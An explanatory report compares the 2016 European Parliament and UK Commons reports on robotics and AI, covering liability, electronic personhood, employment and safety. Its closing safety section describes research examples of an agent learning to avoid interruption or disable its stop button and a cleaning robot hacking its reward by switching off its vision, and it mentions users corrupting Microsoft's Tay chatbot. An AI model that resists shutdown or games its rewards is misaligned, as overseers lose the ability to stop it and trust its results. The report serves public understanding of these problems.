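# European and British parliamentary reports on AI and robotics in 2016

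## The two committees, their powers and what they published

In 2016 two parliamentary committees published early reports on robots and artificial intelligence (AI). On 31 May, the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs released a draft report on civil law rules for robotics, meaning rules on what private people and companies owe one another, for example after an accident. On 12 October, the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published a broader report, which covered topics from research funding to ethics.

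Neither committee could make law. The European committee was preparing to ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, for legislation, while the British committee was checking on its own Government. These different purposes largely explain why the two texts differ so much.

### AI in 2016

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) ("the Commons report") begins by describing how AI had advanced quickly after decades of rather slow progress. The committee put the faster progress down to faster computers, more data and techniques such as deep learning, which trains networks made of many layers of simple calculating units.

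Much of the progress came from machine learning, in which programmers write an algorithm that finds a rule from examples instead of writing the rule themselves. A spam filter, for instance, can be built from many emails that people have already marked as spam or not spam. The algorithm finds which features go with each label and uses them to sort new emails.

The year's best-known result came in March, when AlphaGo, a program built by the London company Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professional Go players, by four games to one. Go is a board game with simple rules but, on average, more possible moves at each turn than chess, and many people had regarded it as an unsolved "grand challenge" for AI. DeepMind told the committee that AlphaGo could only play Go.

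AI systems in 2016 were generally narrow, meaning that each did one kind of task. The committee noted that translation software struggled with syntax and did not grasp what it was translating. General AI, with abilities across most human intellectual tasks, did not exist, and experts disagreed about whether it was possible and when it might arrive.

Most robots in 2016 contained no AI. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee nevertheless covered robotics and AI together because its members expected robots to become the hardware on which learning programs would run.

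The European text set its scope differently. Its author, the MEP Mady Delvaux, asked for a common EU definition of a "smart autonomous robot". Such a robot would gain its autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its surroundings, adapt its behaviour to them, and have some kind of physical body. The ability to learn was optional. The definition could therefore include a machine that never learned but exclude a program without a body, such as one that decided on loan applications. Her introduction, however, covers AI in general.

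### The European Parliament's request for a law

The European work started first, on 20 January 2015, when the Committee on Legal Affairs set up a working group on legal questions raised by robotics and AI. Members of the committees on industry, the internal market and employment joined it, and the group consulted outside experts.

The European Parliament amends and votes on most EU laws, but normally only the Commission can propose them. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Parliament can, by a majority of all its members, ask the Commission to submit a proposal. The Commission may refuse, but it must then give its reasons (Insurance Journal, 2017). Rule 46 of the Parliament's Rules of Procedure governs how a committee prepares such a request.

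Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, was the rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's report and steers it through amendment. Delvaux's draft *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016) is written as a resolution for the whole Parliament to adopt. It begins with recitals, which give reasons in clauses starting with "whereas". The 38 numbered operative paragraphs that follow make requests or state positions. An annex sets out what the proposed law should contain.

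Delvaux's central request was for a directive, a type of EU law that member states write into their national law. She thought civil liability was the right place to start, given how far the technology had developed. She wanted strict liability as the rule, so that an injured person would have to prove the damage and its cause but not anyone's carelessness. She also listed six options for the Commission to study, the last of which was a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots.

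Delvaux also asked for a register of advanced robots, a European agency for robotics and AI, work on technical standards, and common criteria for choosing where developers may test robots in public. Separate passages deal with self-driving vehicles, care robots, surgical robots, the repair and enhancement of the human body, and drones. The annex includes a Charter on Robotics, which consists of ethical codes and model licences.

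Her case for acting at EU level was partly commercial. Member states had begun to write their own rules, which she expected to hinder a technology that crosses borders. She also did not want Europe to have to follow standards that other countries had set.

Six other committees gave opinions on the draft, and several wanted lighter regulation. The Committee on Industry, Research and Energy, for instance, asked that any future legislation provide legal certainty "without stifling innovation", and similar wording appears in several recitals of the amended text. The Committee on Legal Affairs approved that text on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. It reached the full Parliament on 27 January, under the same title, as Delvaux's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Members debated it on 15 February and voted the next day to adopt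 the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the "2017 resolution".

Published accounts differ on the size of the majority. The European Parliament's online procedure file, *Civil law rules on robotics*, lists 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. Two press reports, Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* and the Deccan Chronicle's *Robots and artificial intelligence*, give 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions.

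The press figure is correct. The official minutes, published in Polish as the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), record the roll-call vote on the whole resolution as 396, 123 and 85. The larger figure, two lines higher in the same table, is from a vote on whether to keep the word "strictly" in a recital about the strict liability of manufacturers, operators, owners and users. Whoever compiled the procedure file presumably copied the wrong line.

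The error matters because a request under Article 225 needs a majority of all members, not just of those voting. The Parliament had 751 seats at the time, so the threshold was 376. The resolution cleared it by 20 votes, not the 75 implied by the procedure file.

The two largest groups, the centre-right European People's Party and the Socialists and Democrats, voted for the resolution with few exceptions, and so did most Greens. The liberals voted against it by 43 to 10, and most members of the conservative ECR group abstained. Earlier in the session, an amendment to delete the option of electronic personhood had failed by 285 votes to 313, with 20 abstentions.

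### The House of Commons inquiry

A select committee of the House of Commons is a cross-party group of MPs who are not ministers. The Science and Technology Committee examines the spending, administration and policy of the Government Office for Science and related public bodies. It can take evidence and make recommendations, which the Government must reply to but need not accept.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had been running what it called evidence checks, in which it asked the Government for a short statement of the evidence behind a given policy. According to the committee, the Government was unable to produce one on AI, so the committee decided to hold its own inquiry, hoping to be "soon enough to be productive and late enough to be relevant". UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, the inquiry's official page, gives 22 March 2016 as the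 opening date, a week after AlphaGo's last game against Lee.

The committee asked for written evidence on four matters:

- the effect of robotics and AI on jobs and skills, and how the Government was preparing for it
- whether the UK was making use of the social and economic opportunities
- whether research funding would keep the country at the front of the field
- the social, legal and ethical issues

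It received 67 submissions and heard 12 witnesses on 24 May and 28 June. The witnesses included academics in robotics and AI, people from the robotics and computing industries, an organisation concerned about lethal autonomous weapons, and representatives of the public bodies that fund research. Members also visited DeepMind's London offices on 6 June.

Nicola Blackwood, a Conservative, chaired the committee until 19 July, and the list of members printed in the October report includes no successor. Five members agreed the text on 13 September. The Government published its reply on 16 January 2017, about three months after the report and four days after the Committee on Legal Affairs voted.

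The first of the report's three main chapters covers the economy and work. The second covers ethics and law, including how to check that a system works as intended, how to make its decisions transparent, how to limit bias, and who is accountable when something goes wrong. The third covers research and funding.

The main proposal on ethics from the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Some of the committee's sharpest criticism was of ministers for not delivering what they had announced. In 2013 the Government had named robotics and autonomous systems one of "Eight Great Technologies" in which the UK was to lead the world, and in March 2015 it had promised a Leadership Council to coordinate the field. The committee found no sign of the council and no government strategy for skills and investment, and it asked for both.

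The Commons committee cited the Delvaux draft only once, in paragraph 64 of its report, as an example of an ethical framework. It did not mention that the draft was mainly about liability, and it did not discuss legal personhood for robots.

### Jobs, tax and skills

Both committees expected machines to take over some human work. They differed over what a parliament should do about it.

Social security systems depend heavily on contributions from wages. Delvaux worried that if robots did a large part of the work and the basis of taxation stayed the same, the money for pensions and benefits might run short and inequality might grow. In operative paragraph 23, she proposed that member states seriously consider a general basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. She also proposed that the EU consider whether companies should have to report how much robotics and AI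 contributed to their results, for the purposes of tax and social security contributions.

Delvaux was firmer on the second point in the annex, where she wrote that companies "should be obliged to disclose" the number of smart robots they used, the social security contributions they saved by using robots instead of staff, and the share of their revenue from robotics and AI.

By January 2017 the reporting requirement was gone from the paragraphs on employment, and the call to consider a basic income had become a call for an "inclusive debate" on new employment models and on tax and social systems, with a basic income as one possibility. The Committee on Legal Affairs had also added a call, absent from the draft of May 2016, to examine a tax on the work of robots, or a fee for using them, to fund support and retraining for people who lost their jobs. This call came at the end of Delvaux's recital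 about robots taking over human work.

In February the full Parliament removed both passages. According to its minutes, members voted on the basic income paragraph in two parts. They kept the first, which asked the Commission to study the consequences of automation for social security systems, by 582 votes to 34. They rejected the second, which contained the debate on basic income, by 328 to 286. They also rejected the recital with the robot tax, by 302 to 288. Because they voted on that recital as a whole, this also removed Delvaux's original warning about jobs and social security. They kept another recital, which warned that robotics might concentrate wealth and influence in the hands of a minority, by 309 to 301.

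Press coverage made these defeats sound larger than they were. Insurance Journal reported that lawmakers had rejected a proposal to impose a robot tax, but the Parliament had rejected only a recital calling for the idea to be examined. The basic income text it turned down was also only a request to consider the idea. Agence Europe quoted a tweet in which Delvaux blamed a "coalition of the right" that "refuses an open debate".

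The Socialists and Democrats, her political group, complained in *Robots can facilitate our lives but we must recognise challenges* that the adopted text ignored possible harm to labour markets. This was an overstatement, because the recitals of the 2017 resolution still describe lower-skilled jobs in labour-intensive sectors as more vulnerable to automation, and the European Parliament also asked the Commission to monitor where jobs were appearing and disappearing. But the resolution no longer contained any suggestion about how to share the gains.

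The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began with productivity instead. It cited a 2011 Copenhagen Business School study, which estimated that British manufacturing productivity would rise by 22% if every industry used robots as intensively as the leading country in that industry. It also cited a 2015 Barclays Bank report, which estimated that investing £1.24 billion in automation could add £60.5 billion to the value of manufacturing over ten years. Both figures come from models, and the second implies a return of nearly £50 for every £1 invested, which is hard to accept as stated.

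The committee found no consensus on employment. Some witnesses expected unemployment to rise, while others expected new jobs to make up for those lost, or machines to help people do more in the jobs they had. The committee did not choose between these forecasts, but it concluded that education and training had to change so that people could adapt, which was the one point of general agreement.

Delvaux had also covered skills, citing a Commission forecast that Europe might be short of up to 825,000 information and communications technology professionals by 2020. She wanted more young women to enter digital careers. The Commons committee, though, saw skills as the main answer. It described a "digital skills crisis", said the Government's leadership was lacking, and pressed ministers to publish their overdue Digital Strategy. The Government published it on 1 March 2017.

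## Who pays when a robot causes harm: liability and electronic personhood

Delvaux began her case for new liability rules with robots that learn. In nine recitals of her draft for the European Parliament, she argued that such robots would behave in ways nobody could foresee, and that an injured person might then have no one to hold liable.

### The gap in the law

A robot that learns from its own experience can end up acting differently from another of the same model. Under the law in 2016, a person hurt by such a robot could claim that somebody was careless or that the product was defective, but Delvaux thought both claims might fail.

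A negligence claim succeeds only if the victim can trace the accident to a particular person, such as the maker, owner or user, who could have foreseen and avoided it. If the robot learned the harmful behaviour by itself, there may be no such person.

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, the producer of a defective product must pay even if it was not careless, as long as the victim proves the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. But a robot can leave the factory working properly and later learn dangerous behaviour, which leaves the victim with no manufacturing defect to prove.

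Delvaux saw a similar problem with contracts. She thought the traditional rules did not apply to machines that could choose whom to deal with, negotiate terms and conclude the agreement.

She overstated the gap somewhat when she wrote that the directive covered only manufacturing defects. It treated a product as defective whenever it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect, so it also covered bad design and missing warnings. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, a study commissioned by the Committee on Legal Affairs, Nathalie Nevejans (2016) thought that courts could treat some of the harm caused by robots' new abilities as the result of a defect. Still, the directive gave producers two defences that are well suited to makers of robots that learn: the defect had probably arisen after the sale, or nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time.

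Delvaux also drew a larger conclusion than her argument supports. She wrote that because autonomous robots were no longer simple tools, the law needed rules on how a machine could itself be held responsible. But if fault is hard to prove, a legislature can stop requiring proof of it and still make a person or a company pay for the harm, as most of her proposals would have done.

### Strict liability and the six options

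In operative paragraph 27, Delvaux proposed strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, but she did not settle who would pay. In one recital she suggested starting with whoever was best placed to buy insurance, and in paragraph 29 she suggested that producers insure the robots they made.

Paragraph 28, on how to divide liability, is the weakest part of the scheme. The more a robot could learn or act by itself, the less the other parties, such as its maker and owner, would owe, while anyone who had spent a long time training it would owe more. Delvaux didn't say who would cover the reduction in the maker's and owner's shares, and unless someone did, the victim would not be fully compensated. A manufacturer could also have cut its own liability by making its robots more autonomous. Nevejans worried that judges who knew little about the technology would struggle to apply the paragraph.

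Delvaux's six options for the Commission to study were:

- (a) compulsory insurance, bought by producers or owners
- (b) a compensation fund, mainly for uninsured damage, which could also take in investments, donations and payments made to robots for their services
- (c) limited liability for the manufacturer, programmer, owner or user of a robot with a fund, so that victims could claim for property damage only up to the amount in the fund, with no such limit on other claims
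- (d) a choice between one general fund and a fund for each category of robot, and between a single contribution and regular ones
- (e) a public register linking each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up the limits of its liability and who had contributed
- (f) a legal status of "electronic person" for at least the most sophisticated robots, "with specific rights and obligations", including the duty to make good any damage they caused

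Most of these are parts of one scheme, which already makes a robot a little like a small company, with its own money, a register entry and limited liability for the people behind it. Electronic personhood would have gone further by making the robot itself owe the damages.

The annex, where Delvaux described the law she wanted, includes strict liability, compulsory insurance and a fund for uninsured damage, but not electronic personhood. Its code of conduct for robotics engineers also treats "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents". In one recital, however, she called it "more and more urgent" to address whether robots should have a legal status, which gave readers some reason to think personhood was a serious proposal.

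### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a delivery robot forces a car worth €50,000 off the road. The crash destroys the car and injures the driver, who loses €200,000 because of the injury. The robot's compensation fund holds €30,000.

| Rule | Driver receives | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability with full insurance | €250,000 | nothing |
| Option (c), limited liability for property damage | €230,000 | €20,000 |
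| The robot as sole debtor, with only its fund | €30,000 | €220,000 |

Under option (c), the driver gets €30,000 for the car and the full €200,000 for the injury, because the limit applies only to property. *European Parliament*, an article on the French bioethics site Genethique, was therefore wrong to claim that the fund would free makers, users and owners from responsibility for damage.

The last row is a worst case, showing the effect of personhood without insurance. Delvaux never proposed that a robot should be the only debtor, and she could have combined personhood with insurance.

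In paragraph 26, Delvaux had insisted that, except in cases of property damage, the law should not restrict the damages a victim could recover merely because "a non-human agent" had caused the harm. Option (c) meets this requirement. Making the robot the sole debtor meets it only formally. A court could award the driver the full €200,000 for the injury, but €170,000 would remain unpaid even if the whole fund went towards it. If an insurer covers the robot, the driver receives the full €250,000, but would have received the same if the insurer had covered the owner or the maker, so the robot's legal status adds nothing for the victim.

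### Objections to electronic personhood

Industry objected within weeks. Patrick Schwarzkopf of the German engineering association VDMA said that electronic persons might come in 50 years but not in 10, and that the scheme would be bureaucratic and hold back robotics (Fortune, 2016). He accepted that self-driving cars would soon need a legal framework.

Nevejans finished her study in October 2016. She supported the search for new liability rules and strongly backed paragraph 26, but rejected electronic personhood. She argued that a company can act in law only because people act for it. If a person also acted for the robot, electronic personhood would complicate the law and achieve nothing. If no person did, the law would be treating a machine without consciousness or will as an actor, which she thought impossible then and for a long time to come.

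She also asked which rights would come with the status. Could a farm robot demand leave, or a care robot a salary?

A legislature can choose which rights and duties come with legal personality, so the questions about rights are easier to answer than she allowed. A company can own property and go to court, but it cannot marry. New Zealand has made the Whanganui River a legal person without claiming that it can think. An electronic person could have had the power to hold money, the duty to pay damages and little else, although Delvaux's phrase "specific rights and obligations" did not specify which ones.

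Nevejans's point about compensation is harder to answer. She noted that insurance, perhaps with a fund, would serve victims far better, and both were already on Delvaux's list. She preferred to look for the responsible human in each type of case:

- the programmer of an application, where buyers can write their own software for the robot
- the designer or producer, where the fault lies in the design or production
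- the user or owner, where the robot causes harm in use or while still learning
- the firm that hires out a robot, where several customers have trained it and nobody can tell whose training caused the harm

Nevejans also warned against separate rules for "smart" robots. The parties would argue over whether a robot was smart enough to qualify, and courts would need an expert to decide. One set of rules for all robots might be simpler.

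In March 2018 she took her objections to the Commission in an open letter signed by specialists in AI, robotics, law, medicine and ethics. It had 162 signatures by mid-April and 257 by 8 June. Euronews (2018) quoted its description of electronic personhood as "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". According to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), written by one of the signatories, the letter disputed the assumption that humans could not be held liable for what autonomous robots did. It also argued that a status modelled on that of human beings would give robots rights, in conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights.

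Delvaux replied on 13 April. Hansens reported in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* that she complained the experts had read only part of her report, which asked the Commission to study a legal status for robots, not to create one. She said she preferred to hold liable whoever was best placed to prevent the risk. She was right about the text, though her earlier talk of urgency had helped cause the misunderstanding.

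Defenders of electronic personhood usually argue that companies are legal persons too. According to UP Magazine, the letter's answer was that a company has natural persons behind it to represent and direct it. A robot's owner could presumably do the same for the robot, so this objection does not rule out electronic personhood.

The comparison raises another problem because people use companies to limit what they owe. A business could have a risky robot made an electronic person with very little money, leaving victims with almost nothing to claim. Lawmakers could require insurance or a minimum fund, or let courts hold the owner liable, but then the money would again come from the people and companies behind the robot. An owner who wants limited liability can already get it by having a company own the robot.

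In Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (2017), Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, regretted that most news reports had led with personhood, because he found much else to praise, including the code of conduct, the demand for transparency and the proposed European agency. One such news report was The Independent's *EU to vote on declaring robots to be ‘electronic persons‘*, although the vote was on whether to ask the Commission to examine the idea.

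Winfield called electronic personhood "the solution to a problem that doesn't exist", because humans were the responsible agents. That is a fair criticism of personhood, but proving a claim against those humans was difficult, and EU lawmakers spent the next several years working on that problem.

### What became of the proposals in the EU

The Committee on Legal Affairs had weakened the personhood option by the time it voted in January 2017. Delvaux's amended report dropped the reference to "specific rights and obligations". The Commission would consider the status only "in the long run", and electronic personality would only "possibly" apply to robots that made autonomous decisions. The full Parliament kept this wording.

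The committee also dropped strict liability as the rule, which mattered more because strict liability had been one of Delvaux's main requests. Parltrack's *Activities of Kaja KALLAS related to 2015/2103(INL)* shows that Kallas, an Estonian liberal, wanted to delete the paragraph. Delvaux herself proposed the replacement wording, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)*. Under it, the Commission would first evaluate whether to use strict liability or a "risk management approach", which looks for the person able to minimise the risk and deal with its effects.

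Parltrack's *Activities of Therese COMODINI CACHIA related to 2015/2103(INL)* shows that Comodini Cachia, a Maltese member of the European Parliament, proposed deleting the paragraph on sharing liability. Parliament kept the paragraph in its 2017 resolution but removed the statement that other parties should bear less responsibility as a robot became more autonomous. It wrote instead that greater autonomy should increase the responsibility of the robot's trainer, and added that for the present, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

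Compulsory insurance and a fund stayed in the annex. The committee had also added an option for consumers to jointly claim compensation from manufacturers, but the full Parliament did not adopt it.

The Commission chose to work on existing law. On 16 May 2017, according to the National Law Review, it announced initiatives that would affect the rules on product liability and product safety, and develop certification and insurance schemes for autonomous cars.

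In November 2019 an expert group set up by the Commission rejected electronic personhood in its report *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*. The experts thought existing persons and companies could be held liable for the harm. They also pointed out that an electronic person would need its own funds, which would effectively cap liability, and that victims would try to get round the cap by pursuing the people behind the machine.

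The Parliament agreed in October 2020, when it adopted a second resolution on civil liability, covering AI systems in general, and called legal personality for them unnecessary. It proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems. According to Parltrack's summary, it also wanted an exhaustive list of these systems, which the Commission would review at least every six months. The proposal would have capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage, so the driver in the example would have received the full €250,000 if the delivery robot was on the list.

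The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 kept the requirement of fault but made fault easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Governments and the Parliament did not agree on the proposal, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

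A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, did become law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. It deals quite directly with the gap Delvaux described in 2016:

- Software, including AI, counts as a product.
- Courts assessing a defect must consider a product's ability to go on learning after the sale.
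- Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or its causal role is likely, the court can presume it.

The driver would still need to prove a defect, so this is less than the strict liability Delvaux first asked for. The directive does not create compulsory insurance, a compensation fund or a register of robots.

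### Driverless cars in Britain

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee gave liability only four paragraphs, mostly about driverless cars. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, told the committee that such a car might cause one harm to avoid another, and that the maker, the software developer and the owner might all be liable. The Society also warned against leaving the courts to settle liability, because they develop the law only after something has gone wrong, often at great expense to those involved.

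The committee described but did not judge a plan that the Government had published in July 2016, after the hearings had ended. Compulsory motor insurance would extend to product liability, so that motorists would be covered after handing full control to the car. Motorists or their insurers would then rely on the courts to decide, under existing law, who was responsible.

Parliament passed a simpler version in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. The victim does not have to prove a defect or carelessness. Like Delvaux's option (c), the Act limits compensation for property damage but not for injury. Its limit is the amount of cover that motor insurance must provide, rather than the amount in a fund.

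The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 added a system for authorising self-driving vehicles. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the car is driving itself. For self-driving cars, Britain has adopted liability without fault, backed by compulsory insurance, which is roughly what Delvaux proposed in her annex.

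### The debate since 2025

Lawyers still discuss legal personality, now mostly for AI software rather than robots. *Beyond Personhood* (2025), an article in *Technology and Regulation*, describes a proposal to give AI limited legal standing in high-risk or highly autonomous uses. Supporters expect this to make liability easier to assign and to discourage negligent design. Critics fear it would shield the humans involved, as corporate personhood has sometimes done.

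Some legislatures have decided against the idea in advance. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that bar legal personhood for AI.

The Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reform for England and Wales, returned to the question in July 2025 with a discussion paper, *AI and the Law*. It was concerned that an autonomous system might cause harm for which no person was liable, and it raised legal personality as a possible but radical answer, without recommending it. The Commission thought current systems were probably not advanced enough to justify this, but that AI was developing fast enough to make the question worth discussing now.

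## Safety and human control of robots and AI systems

Besides liability for accidents, both committees considered how to prevent them. Delvaux listed duties for robot designers, while the Commons committee collected evidence that nobody knew how to check a system that keeps learning. That evidence is a problem for Delvaux's list because several of the duties depend on abilities that witnesses in London said engineers did not yet have.

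### Delvaux's duties for designers

Delvaux started from the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. She wrote in recital L of her draft for the European Parliament that these laws must be regarded as directed at designers, producers and operators, because they cannot be converted into machine code.

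Her reason was sound, because a program needs a test that it can compute, and there is no such test for "harm". A surgical robot, for example, cuts people in order to help them. Developers have since partly worked around this by training language models on principles written in ordinary English, but they cannot guarantee that the models will follow them.

Delvaux wanted an EU-wide register of advanced robots so that authorities could trace them, and wanted investigators to have access to a robot's source code when they needed it after an accident. If a robot learns, its source code shows how it learns but not what it has learned. That is stored in numerical weights, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes as "inscrutable". An investigator would also need the weights and the training data, which Delvaux did not mention.

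She considered tests on real streets essential for finding risks, but wanted effective monitoring and common criteria for choosing test areas.

Delvaux's most detailed safety rules are in the Charter on Robotics, which consists of a voluntary code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and "licences" for designers and users. The word "licence" is misleading because the Charter names no authority to issue or revoke one. She asked the Commission only to take the Charter's principles into account when proposing legislation.

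Under the code's precautionary principle, engineers should anticipate effects on safety and take proportionate precautions, while encouraging progress. Delvaux did not say how much evidence of danger should stop a project. She was more definite about research participants, who should normally face no greater risk than in their everyday lives.

The designers' licence includes these duties:

- build in obvious kill switches, as far as "reasonable design objectives" allow
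- make sure that people can reconstruct and trace the steps in a robot's decisions
- make robots identifiable as robots when they interact with people
- obtain a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before testing a robot in a real environment

The last duty is the strongest because it gives someone other than the designer a say. If the ethics committee later judged the work unethical, it could withdraw its approval and require the researchers to stop.

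### Reversibility and the broken cup

Delvaux's code calls reversibility "a necessary condition of controllability". A robot would have a model of which actions it can reverse and how, so that users could undo a mistake.

A household robot clearing a table can move a cup it has put on the wrong shelf, but it can't repair one it has knocked to the floor and broken. The model therefore helps prevent breakage only if the robot consults it before acting and correctly predicts that the cup will fall and break.

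Even with perfect predictions, the robot would need a rule for actions it cannot reverse, and the code does not include one. Banning all such actions would stop it from cracking an egg or giving an injection, so the designer has to decide which irreversible changes matter.

Three weeks after Delvaux's draft, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) discussed a similar case. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but cannot list everything else the robot might damage.

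One alternative is to penalise any change from the room's original state. The robot would then also resist changes made by people, perhaps by taking back a cup somebody had picked up to drink from. Another is to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident.

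Researchers later built tests for this problem. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one in which a simulated agent has to reach a destination without leaving its surroundings in an irreversible state. According to the paper, an agent can avoid side effects in general only if it understands the value of everything around it in relation to its goal, which is much more than a list of reversible actions.

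### Why verification fails for systems that keep learning

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. Engineers can do both quite well for software that does not change. Nick Jennings, of the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 24 May that engineers could largely check two kinds of property if they were willing to pay for the tools (*Oral evidence*, 2016). A safety property means that something bad never happens, such as a lift moving with its doors open, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens, such as the lift reaching the floor where somebody called it.

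Machine learning makes both checks harder. Nobody writes down the rule the system follows, so engineers often have no precise specification to check it against. If the system keeps learning after its release, the engineers' results apply only to the version they tested.

Jennings said that science had no general method for such systems and that basic research was needed. David Lane, a professor at Heriot-Watt University, wrote to the committee that traditional verification methods "cannot extend to these situations". AAAI and UKCRC, which represent AI and computing researchers, described the field as "still very much in its infancy".

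Stephen Muggleton, who spoke for AAAI, wanted tests that would find exactly where a system had failed, so that engineers could retrain it. He pointed out that learning systems have the advantage that they can learn from errors. His method would repair a system after a failure, whereas the proofs Jennings described can rule out some failures in advance.

Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher, was more hopeful. According to UK Parliament's transcript of the second hearing, he said that researchers could achieve verification, but had focused on slightly better performance and treated the interpretation of their algorithms as a secondary goal. He also criticised deep learning as less suitable for verification than some other techniques. The committee reported his point about interpretation but left out this criticism, which mattered more in the long run because today's leading AI systems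 are built on deep learning.

Members heard about a recent example of a system that changed after release, Microsoft's online chatbot Tay, which users taught to make offensive statements within 16 hours. Dave Coplin of Microsoft said that the company had been naive, and that Tay had not gone through the same checks as a product because it was a research project. He would now add filters, though these help only against problems that somebody has anticipated.

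Chris Green, a member of the committee, suggested that carmakers might have an incentive to program driverless cars to be faster but less safe, and cited Volkswagen's diesel engines as evidence that a large company could misbehave. He asked who should be responsible for checking the cars, but neither witness named a body.

### The two technical papers of June 2016

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee cited two pieces of research as signs of progress. The first was a collaboration between DeepMind and Oxford. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) is a mathematical paper about what a learning system learns from being stopped, although the press described its subject as a "kill switch".

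The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a system, or agent, learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for fetching a box from outside and 6 for sorting one indoors. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person stops the robot and brings it in before it earns anything. Going outside is therefore worth 5 points on average, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although its owner wanted it to fetch boxes. In other cases, an agent might learn to disable its stop button.

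Orseau and Armstrong defined "safe interruptibility", which roughly means that being interrupted does not teach an agent to avoid or seek interruptions. They proved that Q-learning, a common method, already has this property. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as if the agent will make the best choice afterwards, whatever it actually does next. Being forced indoors therefore does not lower the robot's estimate of the value of going outside. A related method, Sarsa, learns from the action the agent actually takes next, so it needs a small change to be safely interruptible.

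Pickles, in *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, also quotes the researchers on less dramatic uses of the button, such as taking a robot out of a delicate situation or temporarily using it for a task it had not learned. Their result does not establish when an operator should press the button or whether stopping is safe. For example, a driverless car that stops suddenly on a motorway endangers everyone behind it.

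The second piece of research was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complained that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and speculative. The paper instead describes five problems that researchers could start experimenting on, using the example of an office cleaning robot:

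- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** a robot that earns rewards when it sees no mess switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** people cannot check every decision, so the robot has to learn from limited feedback that it may throw away a sweet wrapper but not a lost phone.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot should try new ways of mopping, but must not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
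- **Distributional shift:** habits the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Safe exploration is difficult because an agent has to try unfamiliar actions to learn. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could foresee every possible failure of a system running a power grid. They suggested letting agents practise in simulation, or explore freely only where they can recover from even the worst action. For example, a small drone can experiment high in the air because there is time to rescue it. Asking a person to approve each risky action may be too slow.

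During the members' visit, DeepMind also mentioned safe exploration as a way of keeping AI within defined constraints. The committee's note of the visit refers readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for an explanation.

Neither paper contained a test that regulators could require companies to pass, so more research was the obvious next step. None of the committee's recommendations would have funded or required such research. The committee listed verification and safety among the issues that needed "ongoing monitoring", and the robotics strategy it requested was meant to promote growth. This is hard to justify, because the committee's witnesses had asked for research. A public funding body had already set up a network on verifying autonomous systems, and the committee could have asked the Government to expand it.

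Delvaux went slightly further. She called for sufficient resources to study the social and ethical challenges of robotics, and in her code she asked funders to request a risk assessment with every research proposal.

### Transparency and bias

During its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move so unusual that commentators thought the program had malfunctioned. AlphaGo could not explain the move, and the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee noted that people could not fully work out the reasons for it either.

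An AI system's opacity does little harm in a board game, but a patient may want a reason for a treatment. Alan Winfield told the committee that investigators had to be able to inspect the logic behind a disastrous decision. Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute distinguished between transparency for programmers, for users and for the public, and said explanations could vary in detail. He thought people might accept an opaque system if statistics showed it was safer, but that they would be giving something up. Good statistics can justify using a system, but they do not help a patient whose case is unusual or an investigator trying to prevent the next accident.

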